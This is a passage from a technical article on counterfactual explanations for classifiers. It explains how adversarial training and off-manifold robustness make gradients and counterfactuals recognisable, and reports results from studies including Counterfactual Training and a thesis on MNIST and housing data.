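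Altmeyer and colleagues' remedy is to drop the generator and add a penalty that is low where the classifier itself gives the target class a high score, so the classifier limits how plausible the result can be. According to *Counterfactual Training*, this worked well for groups of networks whose outputs are averaged and for networks trained to generate inputs as well as classify them. For an ordinary network, the result may still look absurd, and the remaining option is then to change the network.

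### Why adversarial training makes perturbations recognisable

When drawn as a picture, the gradient of an ordinary image classifier looks like noise, while that of an adversarially trained classifier often shows the outline of the object. Researchers call gradients of the second kind perceptually aligned. Attacks and counterfactual searches both follow the gradient, so their results also become recognisable, without a generator.

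*Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* tested whether these perturbations also stay closer to natural images. For each of three small-image datasets, it trained an autoencoder-like generative model and measured the distance between each adversarial example and its reconstruction. The distances were smaller for adversarially trained networks than for ordinary ones, and smaller still when training used stronger attacks.

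The lender's case illustrates the paper's conjecture that adversarial training removes the tilt of the decision boundary. If an attacker can move an applicant's record by an L2 distance of $\epsilon$, the worst move shifts a linear score by $\epsilon \lVert w \rVert$. For the tilted lender, with weights of 2 and 10, that is about $10.2\,\epsilon$. Nearly all of this shift comes from the weight on years, which does not help separate the applicants. If training reduces that weight to zero and adjusts the constant to match, the lender decides every past case as before, but the worst shift falls to $2\epsilon$. The unrestricted search then gives £45,000 and two years.

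The paper tested the idea on points in a plane drawn from two different normal distributions. The ordinary network's boundary tilted along the direction in which the points varied least. Training against a weak attack reduced the tilt, and training against a strong one reduced it more. Two-dimensional data is a simple case, and the paper doesn't prove that the same holds for image networks.

A gradient that people can recognise may still misrepresent how the network decides. The paper cites two older visualisation methods that gave sharp pictures by partly reconstructing the input, whatever the network's decision. It therefore reports a numerical test, in which the pixels with the largest gradients were replaced by a constant and a new network was trained on the altered pictures. If the gradient had found the important pixels, the new network should do badly. A companion test removed the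 pixels with the smallest gradients, and in that test a good gradient should leave accuracy high. Scores on both tests generally rose with the strength of the attack used to train the original network. But because both tests train a new network, they show whether the chosen pixels carry information about the class, and are weaker evidence that the original network used them.

### Robustness off the manifold

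Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, give a more precise account. Split any small random change $u$ to an input into a part along the data manifold and a part perpendicular to it, $u_{\text{off}}$. A classifier is robust off the manifold if the perpendicular part accounts for little of the change in its output, that is, if the ratio

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}\big[(f(x + u_{\text{off}}) - f(x))^2\big]}{\mathbb{E}\big[(f(x + u) - f(x))^2\big]}$$

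is small. For very small changes, $f(x+u) - f(x)$ is just the dot product of the gradient and $u$. The ratio then equals the share of the gradient's squared length that points off the manifold. So a classifier is robust off the manifold exactly when its gradient lies nearly along it. For the original lender the share is 1/5, for the tilted lender 100/104, and for the lender that ignores years it is zero.

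This equivalence does not explain why training should favour robustness in that direction, since the usual methods penalise sensitivity in every direction alike. Srinivas and colleagues answer with a training objective that penalises the squared length of the gradient. Because the two parts of the gradient are perpendicular, the penalty splits in two:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\,\text{loss} + \lambda \lVert \nabla_{\text{on}} f \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert \nabla_{\text{off}} f \rVert^2\,\big]$$

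A classifier needs some sensitivity along the manifold to tell the classes apart, so reducing the middle term eventually raises the loss, while the last term can shrink without raising it. A moderate penalty should therefore remove mostly off-manifold sensitivity, and a heavy one should start to reduce accuracy.

They tested the prediction on CIFAR-10 networks trained with several methods at many strengths, using an autoencoder to estimate the manifold. They judged the networks' gradients by comparing them with the directions in which a diffusion model would change the same images to make them more typical of the data. The results fell into three regimes.

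| Regime | Sensitivity off the manifold | Sensitivity along it | Accuracy | Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak robustness | higher than along it | moderate | high | noise-like |
| Bayes-aligned robustness | lower than along it | about the same as before | high | most recognisable |
| Excessive robustness | low | falling | falls steeply | less recognisable |

The middle regime is named after the Bayes optimal classifier, the best classifier one could build knowing exactly how each class produces its inputs. Srinivas and colleagues prove that the gradient of such a classifier is zero for any part of the input that is independent of the class, such as the background behind a bird if it carries no information about the species. In a version of MNIST with an irrelevant letter "A" added to each picture, an ordinary network was less sensitive to noise on the letter than to noise on the digit,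 and the difference was much greater for an adversarially trained network.

The third regime is the best evidence for the account, because we would not expect a peak if more robustness always gave better gradients. But Srinivas and colleagues have not rigorously proved that robust training produces off-manifold robustness in deep networks, and their estimate of the manifold comes from an autoencoder, with the weaknesses that any autoencoder has.

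Their middle regime also fits poorly with *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability*, which found on CIFAR-10 that gradients improved almost steadily as accuracy fell. The two used different measures of a good gradient, which may explain the disagreement. Or adversarial training may remove both a tilt and non-robust features. Removing the tilt should leave accuracy unchanged, but removing non-robust features should lower it from the start, because Ilyas and colleagues showed that those features predict the class in ordinary pictures.

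### Counterfactuals for robust classifiers

Recognisable gradients matter here only as a means to recognisable counterfactuals. Senthilkumar's bachelor's thesis, *Are Neural Networks Robust to Gradient-Based Adversaries Also More Explainable?* (2024), measured the counterfactuals themselves. It trained one ordinary and three adversarially trained networks on MNIST, and four more on Californian house-price data. It produced the counterfactuals with a slightly simplified version of Altmeyer and colleagues' method, which has no generator that could make them look better than the classifier alone would. Senthilkumar stopped some searches just past the decision boundary and let others continue deep into the target class. Implausibility is a counterfactual's average distance from the nearest real members of the target class, and it is measured on a different scale for each data set.

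| | Accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Implausibility just past the boundary | Implausibility deep in the class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ordinary | 98.1% | 0.2% | 0.437 | 0.390 |
| MNIST, strongest adversarial training | 96.9% | 65.3% | 0.412 | 0.221 |
| Housing, ordinary | 85.7% | 21.7% | 1.673 | 2.358 |
| Housing, strongest adversarial training | 77.1% | 64.7% | 1.196 | 2.762 |

For digits, the improvement was large well inside the class but only about 6% just past the boundary, where minimal counterfactuals lie. However good the classifier is, a minimally changed 3 is still close to a 3. The milder forms of adversarial training gave nearly the same improvement at the boundary without reducing accuracy.

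For houses, the improvement at the boundary was larger, about 29%, but the network's "typical" houses, deep inside the class, became less like real ones. Accuracy also fell by almost nine percentage points. Senthilkumar notes that a small shift leaves a digit readable but can turn one row of a table into a very different case. An attack of this size could therefore change a house's true class, and training the network to ignore such changes would teach it to ignore real differences.

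### Counterfactual training

*Counterfactual Training* puts the search for explanations inside the training itself. In each round, the procedure picks some training examples, gives each a random target class and runs a counterfactual search on the classifier as it then stands. The results enter an objective with four terms:

$$\min_\theta \;\; \text{loss} + \lambda_{\text{div}}\big[E_\theta(x^+) - E_\theta(x'_{CE})\big] + \lambda_{\text{adv}}\,\text{advloss}(x'_{AE}) + \lambda_{\text{reg}}\,\text{ridge}$$

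The first term is the usual classification loss. In the second, $E_\theta$ is the negative of the score for the target class, $x'_{CE}$ is a finished counterfactual and $x^+$ is a real member of that class. Minimising this term raises the score of the real example and lowers that of the counterfactual. Once the counterfactuals resemble real examples, the two effects cancel. The third term trains the classifier to assign the correct label to $x'_{AE}$, a point early in the same search when every feature has changed only slightly. The last term keeps the scores from growing without limit.

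The experiments compare this with ordinary training on four artificial data sets, four tabular ones and MNIST. The first column of numbers shows how much closer successful counterfactuals came to real members of the target class, and the other columns show how often the search succeeded.

| Data | Reduction in implausibility | Search success, ordinary | Search success, counterfactual training |
|---|---|---|---|
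| Separate clusters | 26.3% | 100% | 100% |
| Overlapping clusters | −1.9% (not significant) | 98% | 86% |
| Circles | 58.9% | 51% | 100% |
| Moons | 19.6% | 100% | 100% |
| Census incomes (Adult) | 0.2% (not significant) | 99% | 68% |
| Californian housing | 10.7% | 100% | 100% |
| Credit card default | 10.1% | 100% | 72% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 10.7% | 100% | 94% |
| MNIST | 6.4% | 100% | 100% |

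The gains on real data are modest, and the figure for credit card default excludes the 28% of searches that failed. A second measure, which compares whole sets of counterfactuals with whole sets of real examples, shows larger reductions of about 25% to 94% on six of the nine data sets. On MNIST it shows a deterioration of 70%, but with a standard error of 218% this result is too uncertain to be useful. The MNIST digits shown in the paper look better after counterfactual training.

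Resistance to attack improved greatly on the real data sets, where attacks reduced some ordinary networks' accuracy almost to zero. Accuracy on unaltered inputs stayed about the same except on Give Me Some Credit, where it fell substantially. The paper suggests that meaningless associations had inflated the ordinary network's accuracy there. But accuracy was measured on test data, so the associations must have held for borrowers the network had never seen. They look more like non-robust features that do predict the class.

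A comparison of ways to search for counterfactuals during training supports Altmeyer and colleagues' objection to generators. Their own method gave the best results. Searching through a generative model usually produced smaller gains and was more likely to increase implausibility. Once a generator has made the counterfactuals realistic, they no longer show where the classifier goes wrong, so the second term of the objective has little to correct.

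The training can also make the classifier depend less on features that people cannot change, such as age, by leaving them out of the comparison between counterfactuals and real examples. On the credit card data, the measured sensitivity to age fell to zero. Across the nine data sets, the changes needed for a different decision became about 18% smaller on average, although they grew on the credit card data and MNIST. The paper warns that an unscrupulous owner could use the same tool to make decisions depend on features that some groups find especially hard to change.

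Retraining changes the grounds of the decision, which limits how much it can help someone who has already received one. An applicant refused last month by an ordinary classifier is entitled to know why that classifier refused her. A clear counterfactual from the retrained classifier describes a different function, even if both classifiers would have refused her. The developer, however, wants a different classifier, and the better explanations apply to every decision from then on.

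### Distance, manifold and classifier

The experiments with generators help to separate the two things that Wachter and colleagues blamed, the distance measure and the step outside the space of real images. Jeanneret and colleagues ran their method with both L1 and L2 distance. L1 gave smaller, more local edits, which suited smiles. L2 gave broader edits, which changed more of the ImageNet labels (81% between zebra and sorrel, for example, against 47% with L1). People could recognise the changes to faces under either distance. Goldwasser and Hooker used no distance term and still got readable digits. Once a generator confines the search, the distance mostly determines how much of the picture changes and where.

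Confining the search to the manifold therefore produces changes that people understand, at least for faces and digits. But these changes do not necessarily explain the classifier, as the bearded women and the flow trained without a classifier loss show. Adversarial training can also make the unrestricted search produce recognisable changes without a generator. Much of the unnaturalness of adversarial perturbations thus comes from the classifier's sensitivity to directions in which natural inputs hardly vary.

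The choice of classifier matters even when a generator makes the pictures realistic. Sevellec and colleagues repeated their experiment with an adversarially trained network. Only 83.5% of the pictures reached the target class, down from 100%, but the FID from real pictures of that class fell from 62.5 to 55.7, the best value they observed. They reason that few small changes can reduce the classifier's loss when the network is robust, so the pictures that do change class have to change a great deal.

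For a classifier already in use, the restricted and unrestricted searches are most informative together. For the original lender they stop at L2 distances of 1.5 and 1.34, and for the tilted one at 1.5 and 0.29. A large gap means the classifier is sensitive to something that does not vary among real applicants. Some gap is normal in high dimensions, as the $\sqrt{n/k}$ rule for a random gradient implies, so for images the developer has to compare the gap with $\sqrt{n/k}$.
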